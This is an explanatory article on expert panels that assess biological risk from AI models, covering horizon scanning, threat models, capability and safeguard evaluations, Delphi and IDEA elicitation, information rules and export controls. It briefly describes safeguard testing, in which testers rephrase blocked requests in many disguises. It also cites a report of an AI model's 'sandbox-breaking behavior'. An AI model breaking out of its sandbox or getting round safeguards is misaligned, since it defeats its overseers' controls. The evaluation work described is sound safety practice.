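# Expert groups on AI and biological risk: how they scan for threats, choose what to evaluate and inform decisions

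## Why AI models are assessed for biological risk

Expert groups on AI and biological risk are panels of biologists, AI researchers and security specialists. They advise on whether AI systems could help someone cause an outbreak of disease, and on what developers and governments should do about it. Non-profits, academies, industry bodies and governments convene them. Their members watch for coming advances, help decide which capabilities of a model need testing, and interpret the results. Specialists call the overlap of artificial intelligence and the life sciences AIxBio. One of the groups is the AIxBio Global Forum, an international network run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

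AI has already contributed a good deal to biology. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for using computers to predict protein structures and design proteins, and researchers use AI in the search for vaccines and drugs. But a model that can explain to a student why an experiment failed can give the same explanation to someone who wants to cause harm.

### General-purpose models and biological AI tools

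General-purpose AI models handle many kinds of task, including biological ones. Most are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text. A biologist can ask one to summarise a paper or plan an experiment. Biological AI tools learn from biological data instead, and predict or design things like gene sequences and protein shapes. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Its developers trained it on the structures of about 200,000 proteins that laboratories had worked out by experiment, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies.

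A handful of technology companies make the leading language models, whereas Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes biological tools as the work of many research groups in many countries. He says the tools are fairly cheap to develop and mostly open for anyone to download and modify, which makes any safeguards easy to remove. He also expects the computing power behind a model to be a less reliable guide to risk for biological tools than for chatbots. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 biological tools across 76 countries, and developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

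General-purpose and specialised biological models are becoming harder to tell apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can now design new proteins using only reasoning and code, and that an internal research model matched or beat specialised models on many design tasks. Predicting a protein's complete structure remained a weakness, and specialised models still helped to supply sequences and pick candidates for the laboratory. These are a company's results about its own products and should be discounted somewhat, but OpenAI's dedicated biology model is further evidence that the distinction is blurring. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, released in October, has exactly the same weights (the numbers that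 fix how a model behaves) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra. It received no extra training and differs only in which questions it refuses and who may use it.

### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

An early and influential way of sorting the dangers attaches a different worry to each kind of AI. Language models, argued Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, could lower barriers, so that people with modest skills manage what only experts could manage before. Biological design tools, his name for the biological AI tools that help to design proteins and other agents, could raise the ceiling: skilled people might do what nobody could do before. He set out the combinations in a table of four cells, which supposes that nobody has put safeguards in place:

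| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without biological design tools** | Only a small number of actors can cause large-scale harm | More people can reach the capabilities that already exist |
| **With biological design tools** | The ceiling of capabilities rises | The ceiling rises, and more people can reach it |

Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time. Later groups have kept his distinction, sometimes in different words. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the record of a June 2025 roundtable of over 50 experts, calls the spread of capability to more people "diffusion" and the growth of what the most capable can attempt "amplification". NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which about 40 specialists signed in association with the AIxBio Global Forum, still describes the two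 risks as lower barriers and a higher ceiling.

A single type of tool can raise more than one worry. Sandbrink points out that a design tool would also help unskilled people if its designs worked the first time, without trial and error in the laboratory. A language model can also operate a design tool for someone who cannot write code. Halstead judged such combinations too immature to empower a novice, but he was writing well before the current generation of models. People therefore worry most about the bottom right-hand cell of the table.

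Several people at the Federation's roundtable raised the serious objection that much of laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. Experiments also vary, and data are patchy. A model could therefore make information much easier to get without lowering these other barriers.

### From a scan to a decision

The assessments try to find out whether they still stand. The work involves scanning for threats, choosing what to evaluate, testing, estimating the risk and then deciding what to do. Real cases are unpleasant and their details are best left out, so the example here is a small dairy that fears AI will help its rivals copy its best cheese.

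An expert group begins with a *horizon scan*, a structured, repeated search of the life sciences for coming developments that could change the risk. For instance, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) identifies data as a continuing constraint on biological models and notes that some companies are getting around it with private datasets.

A scan turns up far more than anyone can test, so the dairy needs a *threat model* to help it choose. This is a stated account of who might cause harm, in what setting and by what steps. In one such account, the rival has no trained cheesemaker, buys one wheel, works out the recipe, ripens copies in an ordinary cellar and has them in the shops by winter. The account will include a *bottleneck*, a step that the actor cannot complete without help. Here, the rival can buy milk and find recipes but cannot work out why the rind keeps cracking. An AI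 model may therefore threaten the dairy if it can diagnose a cracked rind, but not if it can only recount the history of cheese. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a plan by specialists who test AI models, applies the same reasoning to biology, where a higher score on a knowledge test may mean little if the actor still lacks materials, laboratory capacity or hands-on skill.

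Then comes testing, of which there are several sorts.

- A *capability evaluation* tests how well a model or system performs specified tasks. The dairy might describe fifty failed cheeses to the model and count the correct diagnoses. A real and equally harmless case is Bio-Probe, which Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes from OpenAI's documents. The company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model had to estimate the probability that each experiment would support a given hypothesis.
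- A *safeguard evaluation* tests whether the controls on a system prevent or limit harmful help. If the AI company had agreed to block questions about the dairy's recipe, testers would ask for it in many disguises and count how often an answer came through.
- An *uplift study* is an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without AI access. Forty beginners make cheese, half of them with an AI model and half with only a search engine, and judges who do not know which is which score the results.

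The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, defines a benchmark as a set of questions or tasks that evaluators can easily repeat with different models. In a red-team exercise, people act as adversaries and adapt as they go.

None of the three tests measures how likely the dairy is to lose its market. That takes a *risk assessment*, which uses the threat model and the evidence to judge how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The dairy would need to estimate, for example, how many rivals would try and how many have a cellar. NTI states that no evaluation of these kinds directly measures biological risk.

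Last comes a decision. According to NTI, a developer might respond to the findings with stronger safeguards, tighter limits on who can use the model, closer monitoring or a different release plan. For example, Anthropic's latest release offers one underlying model in two versions, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The widely available version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations have to apply for the more permissive Mythos 5.2.

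The National Academies recommended an "if-then" strategy. If researchers assemble a certain kind of dataset, the strategy is to watch for the capability that such data would make possible, and to reassess the risk if that capability appears. The reasoning is that a biological model can learn only from data that exist, so the data give the earliest warning. This is a sensible way to avoid restricting research because of a prediction, but it depends on choosing the right datasets to watch.

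### Origins in the oversight of dual-use research

Much of the thinking behind these assessments predates AI models. Biologists have long had to deal with dual-use research, legitimate science that someone could also misuse. The Federation of American Scientists names the 2011 experiments on H5N1 influenza among the controversies that alerted policymakers, and notes that the United States has since reconsidered and strengthened its oversight of work on potential pandemic pathogens. In 2018 the National Academies published a framework for judging the risks of synthetic biology, the engineering of living systems. Its four factors are how usable the technology is, how usable its product would be as a weapon, what an actor would need, and how defenders could mitigate the harm. In their 2025 report on AI, the Academies ask evaluators to base their threat models on the same four factors.

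The older oversight does not suit AI well, though. Participants in the Federation's roundtable observed that many risk frameworks assume that only a fairly small set of well-resourced actors and institutions have dangerous capabilities. That assumption does not fit a chatbot with a very large number of users or a free tool on a university's website.

Governments and companies began working together on AI and biological risk in the autumn of 2023. A White House executive order of 30 October gave US agencies duties in this area, and on 29 November the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brought 51 people together in Washington. The center's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) lists representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, officials from the White House and five US departments, and British officials who joined remotely.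 Remarks were not for attribution. The organisers asked what legal requirements the US needed beyond the executive order, and how to hold developers accountable for protecting the public.

The Center's published takeaways were its own, not a consensus of the participants. It wanted agencies to put pandemic-level threats first, and it wanted the government to forbid the release of highly capable models until evaluators had tested them for such threats and developers had dealt with whatever the evaluators found. It also wanted a lasting forum where companies and biosecurity experts could exchange sensitive information, because developers knew too little about the threats and biosecurity experts knew too little about the models. This last argument is still the best short case for having expert groups. Participants at the meeting hardly discussed biological design tools, which was a large gap.

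The Center acknowledged that nobody yet knew how far the models would lower the barriers to a biological weapon, but argued that governments should require safety measures even without that evidence. Whether this is prudence or overreach depends a good deal on how soon one expects the evidence.

Tests of AI models for biological risk appeared quickly. When the Frontier Model Forum published its classification of evaluation methods in December 2024, it listed eighteen public documents that described or mentioned evaluations of biological risk, fifteen of them from that year. The classification covered only language models.

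### Why the tests need expert judgement

The biological risk from AI cannot be estimated statistically, because there are only a handful of incidents, known mostly from company statements. The Federation of American Scientists records that most attempts at biological attack by non-state groups have failed, and cases that involve AI are rarer still. In September 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported the company's statement that it had stopped, among other misuse, research that could have led to biological weapons. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project on its own.

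Testers who question a chatbot mostly want to learn whether it can pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have. Halstead points out that with a design tool, they might have to find out whether it can produce dangerous knowledge that nobody has, and that the only way to check could be to make a new virus and study it. Evaluators can't simply run that experiment, so he suggests that governments review the published literature for signs that existing tools have capabilities of concern. Other evaluators use harmless stand-ins. Both approaches need someone with the right training to judge how closely the substitute resembles the real thing.

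Assessments of biological risk also go out of date. One participant at the Federation's roundtable said that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022. An exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran in 2023 and 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve the quality of attack plans over the internet alone. That result was useful for judging the models of the day, but it is weak evidence about those of 2026. Biological tools have advanced too. In March 2025 a National Academies committee wrote that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* has since reported that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose complete genomes, 16 of which became working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The committee's statement now needs qualifying, although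 bacteriophages do not infect people and are far from the pandemic virus it had in mind.

Meanwhile, the developers place their own models close to the levels at which they have promised to do more. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has separate sets of tests for High biological capability and for Critical, the top level. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's conclusion that both of its new models meet the High threshold. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, the second of its biology thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have reversed the decision.

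## Setting up an expert group: mandate, members and information rules

An outside panel that could inspect a developer's tests and overrule its verdict would address thezvi's complaint about Anthropic, but none of the groups described below has that power. Whoever sets up an expert group has to decide what it is for, who joins, whether to publish members' names and what information members may share with one another. Rules that allow the group to give one kind of advice often prevent it from giving another.

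### The AIxBio Global Forum

The Forum first met online on 10 and 11 April 2024. NTI counted more than 25 participants, including staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Participants also wanted to involve countries without advanced AI, since an outbreak could reach them anyway. One participant said countries would be exposed to the risks of AI even if they had not made the investment needed to benefit from it.

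NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) compares seven existing bodies that the Forum might copy. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, has authority and 193 member countries, but it takes two years on average to agree a standard, which is longer than ChatGPT had existed when NTI made the comparison. NTI also doubted that governments would agree to create a UN body for AI. It preferred an independent organisation that could start at once, like the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a foundation that develops practical biosecurity tools. NTI acknowledged that such a body may have limited reach because it lacks official ties, and left open a later move into a UN agency or an existing AI non-profit.

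NTI hoped the Forum would become independent, with its own staff, within two to three years. In 2026 NTI was still convening the Forum's groups.

Technical working groups do the detailed work and pass their results to the full Forum for discussion, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, the network's home page. The first two groups met online in autumn 2024 and drew more than 50 experts in total. Teran, writing for NTI, describes both sessions. On 25 September the group on biological design tools discussed safeguards. Its members wanted standards for recording how someone has used a tool, so that DNA suppliers could better judge a customer's intentions. They also wanted screening to check a protein's structure or likely function, not only its resemblance to known pathogens and toxins.

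The group on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations met on 17 October and settled on three priorities: sound ways to spot advances in AI and the life sciences that might change the risk; standard methods for evaluating models, above all ones that third parties could use; and a broad account of the risks that specialists could give to non-specialists. These aims are very general, as one might expect from a single online session. The first, at least, has since led NTI to publish horizon scans.

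### Advising, setting methods or certifying

In 2026 NTI launched a third group with a narrower job, the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice. NTI's partners in the group are Concordia AI, which works in China and Singapore, and SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk and provides technical advice. The members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run biological evaluations. NTI explains that evaluators in different places use different methods, so people can mistake a difference between two tests for a difference between two models. The group is meant to agree on common terms and on the minimum information that every report of a result should include.

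The group will not test or certify models, audit a company's safety framework or decide whether a model should be released. There are good reasons for these limits. A certifier needs access to unreleased models, and a developer could use a mistaken certificate to defend an unsafe release. Rival companies and countries are also more likely to join a group that cannot rule against them. But the group's conventions will be voluntary, so developers can ignore them. The group does not appear to have published any of its promised work yet, so it is unclear whether evaluators will adopt it.

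Other groups advise governments. INHR, an organisation with a Geneva office, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, run an unofficial dialogue between Chinese, American and other experts, mostly about military AI. In May 2024 they added a working group on AIxBio. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* makes twenty recommendations, some of them firm. Governments should regularly require the most important safety evaluations, and testers should not try to confirm a risk in the laboratory if that could create something dangerous. The wording is very soft on more divisive questions, with governments asked, for example, to "consider under what circumstances" it might be appropriate to regulate open-source models. Soft wording is probably to be expected in places when organisations in Tianjin, Geneva and Baltimore all have to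 accept the text.

A small meeting with one task can be more specific. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* records a workshop of 15 policy experts in Washington on 7 May 2026. Their task was to turn measures against AI-enabled threats, proposed at an earlier workshop, into plans that covered the resources each would need, the people who would have to agree and the likely obstacles. The drawback is that a workshop, unlike a standing group, cannot return to its advice when the models change.

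### Open or invited, with or without companies

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 science academies, ran the best trial of a more open design. The trial concerned the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The treaty's member states were considering a two-stage scientific advisory body. A large group, open to experts from every member state, would gather information on a topic, and a smaller group would then examine it.

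The academies rehearsed this with AI as the topic. They held an online meeting in November 2023 to focus the questions, then brought 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste in February 2024, with 20 observers online. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* lists a scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran as a rapporteur, and a scientist from an American national laboratory played the science adviser. The participants accepted a common record of the discussion but did not try to make recommendations.

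The organisers concluded that the trial had worked. Scientists from countries on bad terms had produced an agreed text on AI and biology in two days. But the first meeting was by invitation too, so the trial did not test an open first stage, where any government can send anyone it likes.

A large, varied group seems more useful for choosing what to study than for doing the study. The variety of participants helped in Trieste, where one discussion suggested that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries and another suggested that AI could widen it. The participants concluded that the two discussions differed because the optimists had considered who could get the tools but not who could afford to run them. But most of the points raised in Trieste had already come up at the online meeting, and the participants wanted a temporary group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists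 and AI specialists to go further.

Company staff pose a harder problem. They know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, and without them a group may design tests that nobody can run. But they also have an interest in the outcome, since a stricter test can delay a product. In its 2024 plan, NTI called industry support vital and wanted companies represented in the Forum's governance. It also wanted the Forum's advice to be free of undue political influence, and proposed openness about money as one protection.

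The Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies whose models need testing. Developers may well speak more freely among themselves than in front of critics, but outsiders have reason to discount what they agree on. The Forum's work is also used beyond its membership. The 2026 working group plans to build on existing classifications of biological evaluations, and NTI links to the Forum's classification as an example. This saves time and gives everyone familiar terms. But the working group also covers biological AI tools, which the Forum's classification leaves out, so it will have to add a good deal.

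Even if companies were left out, some members would still have conflicts of interest. SecureBio has assessed several models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio (2026) also announced that the European Commission had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, after an earlier contract from the US government. This experience makes its advice valuable, and it has published principles to protect its independence. Still, an organisation that makes evaluations has a stake in which methods become standard, and so do the other evaluators in the working group.

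### Getting Chinese and American experts into one group

Governments have their own network for the science of AI evaluation. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so for now the unofficial groups are some of the few places where Chinese and American evaluators can compare methods.

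Unofficial talks sometimes lead to official ones. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits the dialogue with helping to prepare a meeting of the American and Chinese governments in Geneva in May 2024. This is plausible but hard to verify, and the meeting was about military uses of AI.

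Even willing governments may not know what to do with technical advice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that can evaluate models and also has authority over security and diplomacy. An unofficial group can supply some of the missing expertise, but there may be no government office to receive its findings.

The unofficial groups also share many of their people. Five of the fifteen organisations that endorsed the INHR/CNAS recommendations, including Concordia AI and Tianjin University, have someone on the AIxBio Global Forum's public member list. One of the rapporteurs in Trieste is also on that list. This overlap helps ideas spread, but when two groups reach the same conclusion, the same people may have contributed to both.

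### Names and attribution

All of these groups have to choose how much to reveal about their members, and they have chosen differently.

| Group | Who takes part | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| AIxBio Global Forum | Policymakers, researchers and company staff | The 19 members who chose to appear, out of more than 25 |
| Working group on evaluation practice | Invited evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US | No names |
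| InterAcademy Partnership trial | Invited scientists from 32 countries | A list of participants |
| INHR/CNAS dialogue | Retired generals, diplomats, specialists and company staff | The 15 organisations that endorsed the recommendations |

The evaluation group and the Trieste meeting both used the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule is meant to let an evaluator admit, for example, that her employer's published test has a serious flaw. NTI reminds members that they remain bound by their other duties of confidence, so the rule alone does not make information free to share.

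Also keeping the membership secret may protect a Chinese or American evaluator whose superiors or government would disapprove of the people she meets with. But readers of the group's guidance will not know whether most of the people who wrote it worked for AI developers, or whether the group included any laboratory scientists. Trieste shows that a group can publish a list of participants and still keep their remarks anonymous.

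The secrecy does less harm here than it would in a body that certified models, because other evaluators can judge a proposed method on its merits. But the group could name the organisations involved, or at least publish how many members work for developers, governments and independent evaluators. Members could still speak almost as freely, and outsiders could check for an obvious imbalance.

### What members may show one another

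In 2024 NTI expected the Forum's discussions to raise information hazards, the field's term for information that could help someone do harm. Another difficulty it saw was that developers might regard the details of their safeguards as trade secrets. It left the information rules to later meetings.

The 2026 group has strict information rules. Members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and their analysis must stay general. They may not share exact prompts, ways round safeguards, unpublished test questions or unpublished results. Removing an organisation's name from a confidential result does not make it acceptable to share. NTI will not ask prospective members for confidential information when it interviews them.

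This makes meetings across borders much easier to hold, and a leak would reveal little. But it also keeps out most of what an evaluator would want to see. A developer's published report may give a score but omit the questions, the settings used and the failed attempts. The 2026 group therefore depends on what developers choose to publish, and is not the forum for sensitive information that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had asked for.

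The group can partly get round this by outlining a study in general terms that each organisation can then run internally with its own confidential material. If the organisations choose to publish comparable results, everyone learns something without seeing anyone else's secrets.

Some evidence would remain unavailable even under looser rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments often classify the relevant data, particularly data on how states use AI. Researchers who study whether AI helps with weapons may also accidentally break national security laws or treaties, which is another reason they often use harmless stand-ins.

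### Export controls on evaluation work

Two sets of US export regulations restrict the sharing of sensitive biological information. The Commerce Department's rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including unpublished knowledge of how to produce certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's stricter rules cover military technology. Under either set, revealing controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States, even in conversation, counts as exporting it to that person's country. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American who shares AI prompts containing such information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which legally counts as an export to Canada.

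Evaluators may run into US export controls because they try to draw dangerous information out of a model. Even a model trained entirely on public data can combine that data into new information that the law controls. Many of the best biosecurity experts are not American, and a licence to work with them can take a month or more, while companies want their tests finished in weeks. A company can then delay its product, use only American testers, or go ahead without a licence and risk a penalty. The Commerce Department's rules are looser for many exchanges with nationals of 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons, but the State Department's rules make no similar allowance for biological agents.

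Bloomfield and his co-authors cite no case in which the government punished an evaluator, so the known harm so far is uncertainty and delay. Companies seem to take this problem seriously. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to run such tests without individual licences, though a company has its own reasons to want fewer rules. Bloomfield and his co-authors also see a benefit in the controls. A developer may be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreigners, so it has a reason to test the model properly.

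Chinese evaluators face the greatest difficulty. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) notes that the State Department has a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. AI companies would therefore probably have to exclude them from tests designed to elicit weapons-related answers. This would largely explain why a group with Chinese and American members would admit only public information, since both sets of regulations exempt material that is already generally available. NTI does not give this as its reason, but its ban on exchanging "technical data or technology" uses the legal terms from each set.

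The government can also restrict a model itself. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes this as the first use of export controls to limit foreign access to leading AI models and gives cybersecurity as the stated concern. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. While it lasted, foreign evaluators could not have tested either model.

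Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed a separate control on the weights of advanced models, which the government had said it would not enforce. This does not solve the evaluators' problem, which comes from older controls on biological information. Bloomfield and his co-authors want official guidance with guaranteed response times, and an exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. They suggest the exemption might cover only people from low-risk countries. Such an exemption would help a British expert who tests models in San Francisco, but probably not a working group with members from China.

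## Running a horizon scan

These secrecy and export rules hamper horizon scanning less than testing, because a scan can draw mostly on published papers, product announcements and interviews about general trends. But a scan consists largely of opinions about things that don't exist yet, so much of the method is designed to keep experts from agreeing with whoever speaks most confidently.

### Choosing a scope and collecting signals

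The organisers first decide what field to cover, how far ahead to look and who will read the result. How they define the field affects which issues they find. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) used a wider definition of bioengineering than an earlier scan and so included two issues that the old definition would have excluded: implants that could give people new senses, and who should govern drugs and devices that sharpen thinking.

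They also have to specify how broad an "issue" should be. Broad topics tend to score well because they contain many smaller ones, but most people already know about them, and they are too vague to inform decisions. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) gave participants an example written at five levels of breadth, from dual-use research in general to a single symposium about pausing one type of it. They asked for issues near the middle of that range, such as changes in how governments regulate that type of research.

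Participants then look for signals, early signs that something is changing. For the recent scan *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators*, 18 experts each collected up to five issues by asking colleagues, following social media, and reading news, reports and recent papers. Software can search more widely. The World Economic Forum and the publisher Frontiers used an AI workflow to screen more than 1,200 candidates for their 2026 list of ten emerging technologies, and experts then assessed those that remained, according to *Tech race moves from AI to factories, hospitals, and power grids* (2026). RAND's automated observatory applies a similar idea to biological AI tools. Software mostly finds what people have published, but interviews can also uncover failed projects and unannounced plans.

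A signal can support more than one reading. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026) reports that the 16 working bacteriophages mentioned in the first section came from 302 designs, a success rate of about one in nineteen. The team designed them with Evo, an AI model of DNA. It is reasonable to be alarmed that an AI model composed any working genomes at all, but also to be sceptical because of how much help it needed. The team had to give Evo extra training, write prompts and filter its output, all specifically for this kind of virus, and Evo can model whole genomes only for some organisms with small ones. The success rate is probably the most useful detail to record, since a later team that got 160 viable designs out of 300 would show how quickly the method was improving.

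### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Next the organisers merge duplicates and cut the list, sometimes severely. In the exercise reported in *80 questions for UK biological security*, 41 experts proposed 450 research questions and kept 80.

Most groups choose which issues to keep with some version of the Delphi method. Experts answer the same questions privately, see how the others answered and why, and then answer again, usually without knowing who gave which answer. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review, lists reduced social pressure as a major strength of the method. For example, a junior researcher can give a professor's favourite issue a low score with less risk of harming their relationship.

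The IDEA protocol is a more recent version of Delphi. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

1. Investigate: each participant looks into the question and privately writes down a first estimate.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates. Participants compare evidence and find out whether they have read the question in the same way.
3. Estimate: each participant privately gives a second estimate. Nobody has to agree with anybody else.
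4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, for instance by taking their mean.

When the answer is a number, the facilitator usually asks each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies in that range (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, 2026). Asking this way tends to reduce overconfidence. The primer suggests practising on something harmless, like tomorrow's temperature at noon.

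The protocol has done fairly well when researchers have checked it against events. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people for 14 forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish on one reef. They then compared the forecasts with later measurements. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate. The typical improvement was modest, about a tenth of the gap between the best and worst scores. Even before the discussion, most of the eight groups did at least as well as the typical individual.

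Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted participants' accuracy. Participants were also overconfident. Their initial ranges should have contained the truth 80% of the time but did so only about 69% of the time.

The reef forecasts were about quantities that could be measured within months. People in a horizon scan often have to judge whether something will matter in ten years, so the reef results are better evidence for short factual forecasts than for scores of importance. Kemp and colleagues cite a review that found a long-term Delphi study of the health sector accurate on 14 of 18 issues. That is encouraging, but the sample is small.

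### The bioengineering scans of 2017 and 2020

The two scans by Wintle, Kemp and their colleagues are good examples of the full procedure. Both groups held their workshops in Cambridge, England, and about half of the second group had taken part in the first scan.

| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, based in the UK and US | 38, from six continents |
| Issues after merging duplicates | 70 | 83 |
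| Issues on the short list | 34 | 41 |
| Issues in the published list | 20 | 20 |
| Workshop | November 2016 | October 2019 |
| Publication | November 2017 | May 2020 |

Participants gave each issue a single score, up to 1,000, for how plausible, new and consequential it was. Some people score more generously than others, so the organisers converted each score to a z-score. They took the score, subtracted that person's average and divided by that person's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary:

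z = (score − person's average) ÷ person's standard deviation

Suppose a generous expert's scores average 700 and a severe expert's average 300, each with a standard deviation of 100. If the generous expert gives an issue 800 and the severe one gives it 400, both scores convert to a z-score of 1. The organisers then averaged the z-scores for each issue across the group.

The organisers also planned the discussion carefully. In 2017 participants could keep an issue that was about to be dropped, and they kept two. Two or three people, usually not specialists in the subject, investigated each shortlisted issue before the workshop. In 2020 the person who had proposed an issue could not speak about it until at least three others had.

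The 2020 organisers also appointed four secret devil's advocates, two to propose more speculative issues at the start and two to argue against the dominant view at the workshop. Six of the nine speculative proposals reached the short list and four reached the final twenty, a much higher rate than for the other participants' proposals. Experts seem to hold back odd ideas unless asked for them.

Eleven of the final twenty issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top twenty before the second round of scoring. Kemp and colleagues conclude that discussion shifted people's views. But only 25 of the 38 participants came to the workshop, so some of the change may have come from the absences. The scores also can't show whether the final list was better than the first.

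Some of the predictions can now be checked. In 2017 Wintle and colleagues listed human genome editing among the issues for the next five years, and within that time He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. They were also right that vaccine platforms that could adapt quickly to a new pandemic would matter, but they expected this to take more than ten years. By May 2020 many of the Covid-19 vaccines in testing used such platforms.

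The 2020 list did well to include designing proteins for a chosen function, with help from machine learning, among its issues for the next five years. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry rewarded closely related work. Grading all forty issues would be fairer than judging the scans by striking cases like these. Kemp and colleagues suggested systematic reviews of accuracy alongside future scans.

### A worked example with five experts

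The dairy from the first section can show how much the choice depends on the arithmetic. It has one place left on its list of developments to watch and two candidates: a cheap sensor that tracks how a cheese is ripening, and a public archive of photographs of cracked rinds, each labelled with its cause. Five experts score each candidate out of 1,000. The scores are invented, and to keep the example simple, the dairy doesn't convert them to z-scores.

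| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, first round | 600 | 650 | 550 | 500 | 600 | 580 | 600 |
| Archive, first round | 400 | 450 | 500 | 950 | 1,000 | 660 | 500 |
| Sensor, second round | 550 | 600 | 550 | 500 | 600 | 560 | 550 |
| Archive, second round | 700 | 450 | 750 | 900 | 950 | 750 | 750 |

After the first round, the dairy keeps the archive if it compares mean scores and the sensor if it compares medians. High scores from experts D and E raise the archive's mean, but its median is the middle score, which is low.

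In the discussion, D points out that a model trained on the archive might solve the rival's one unsolved problem, the cracking rind. A and C had not thought of this and raise their scores. B still thinks the archive is a waste of time. The archive now wins on either measure. A dairy that used medians and skipped the discussion would have dropped it.

The median would have been the better choice if D and E's scores had reflected only a fondness for photographs. It limits the influence of a few eccentric scorers, while the mean gives more weight to a few people who may know something the others don't. For rare and serious dangers the mean is probably safer, at least when choosing what to discuss, because a mistaken inclusion wastes only ten minutes. The organisers should choose between the two before they see the scores.

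### NTI's scans

NTI uses a simpler method, in which a consultant, Nikki Teran, interviews people and writes up what they tell her. According to the series' home page, *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, NTI will publish an edition every six months, based on published work, the views of roughly 10 to 20 experts and a review by the Forum's working group on horizon scanning. NTI mentions no scoring or second round.

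For the Winter 2025-2026 edition, which NTI published in March 2026, she drew on 21 experts from universities, industry and policy in late 2025. She reported four main trends: language models were gaining access to biological tools, laboratories were becoming more automated, good data remained scarce, and researchers were trying to model biology at different scales, up to whole cells. One of her best signals of how fast tools spread was Boltz-1, an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3 that came out six months after it, had comparable abilities and was trained with a quarter of the computing power.

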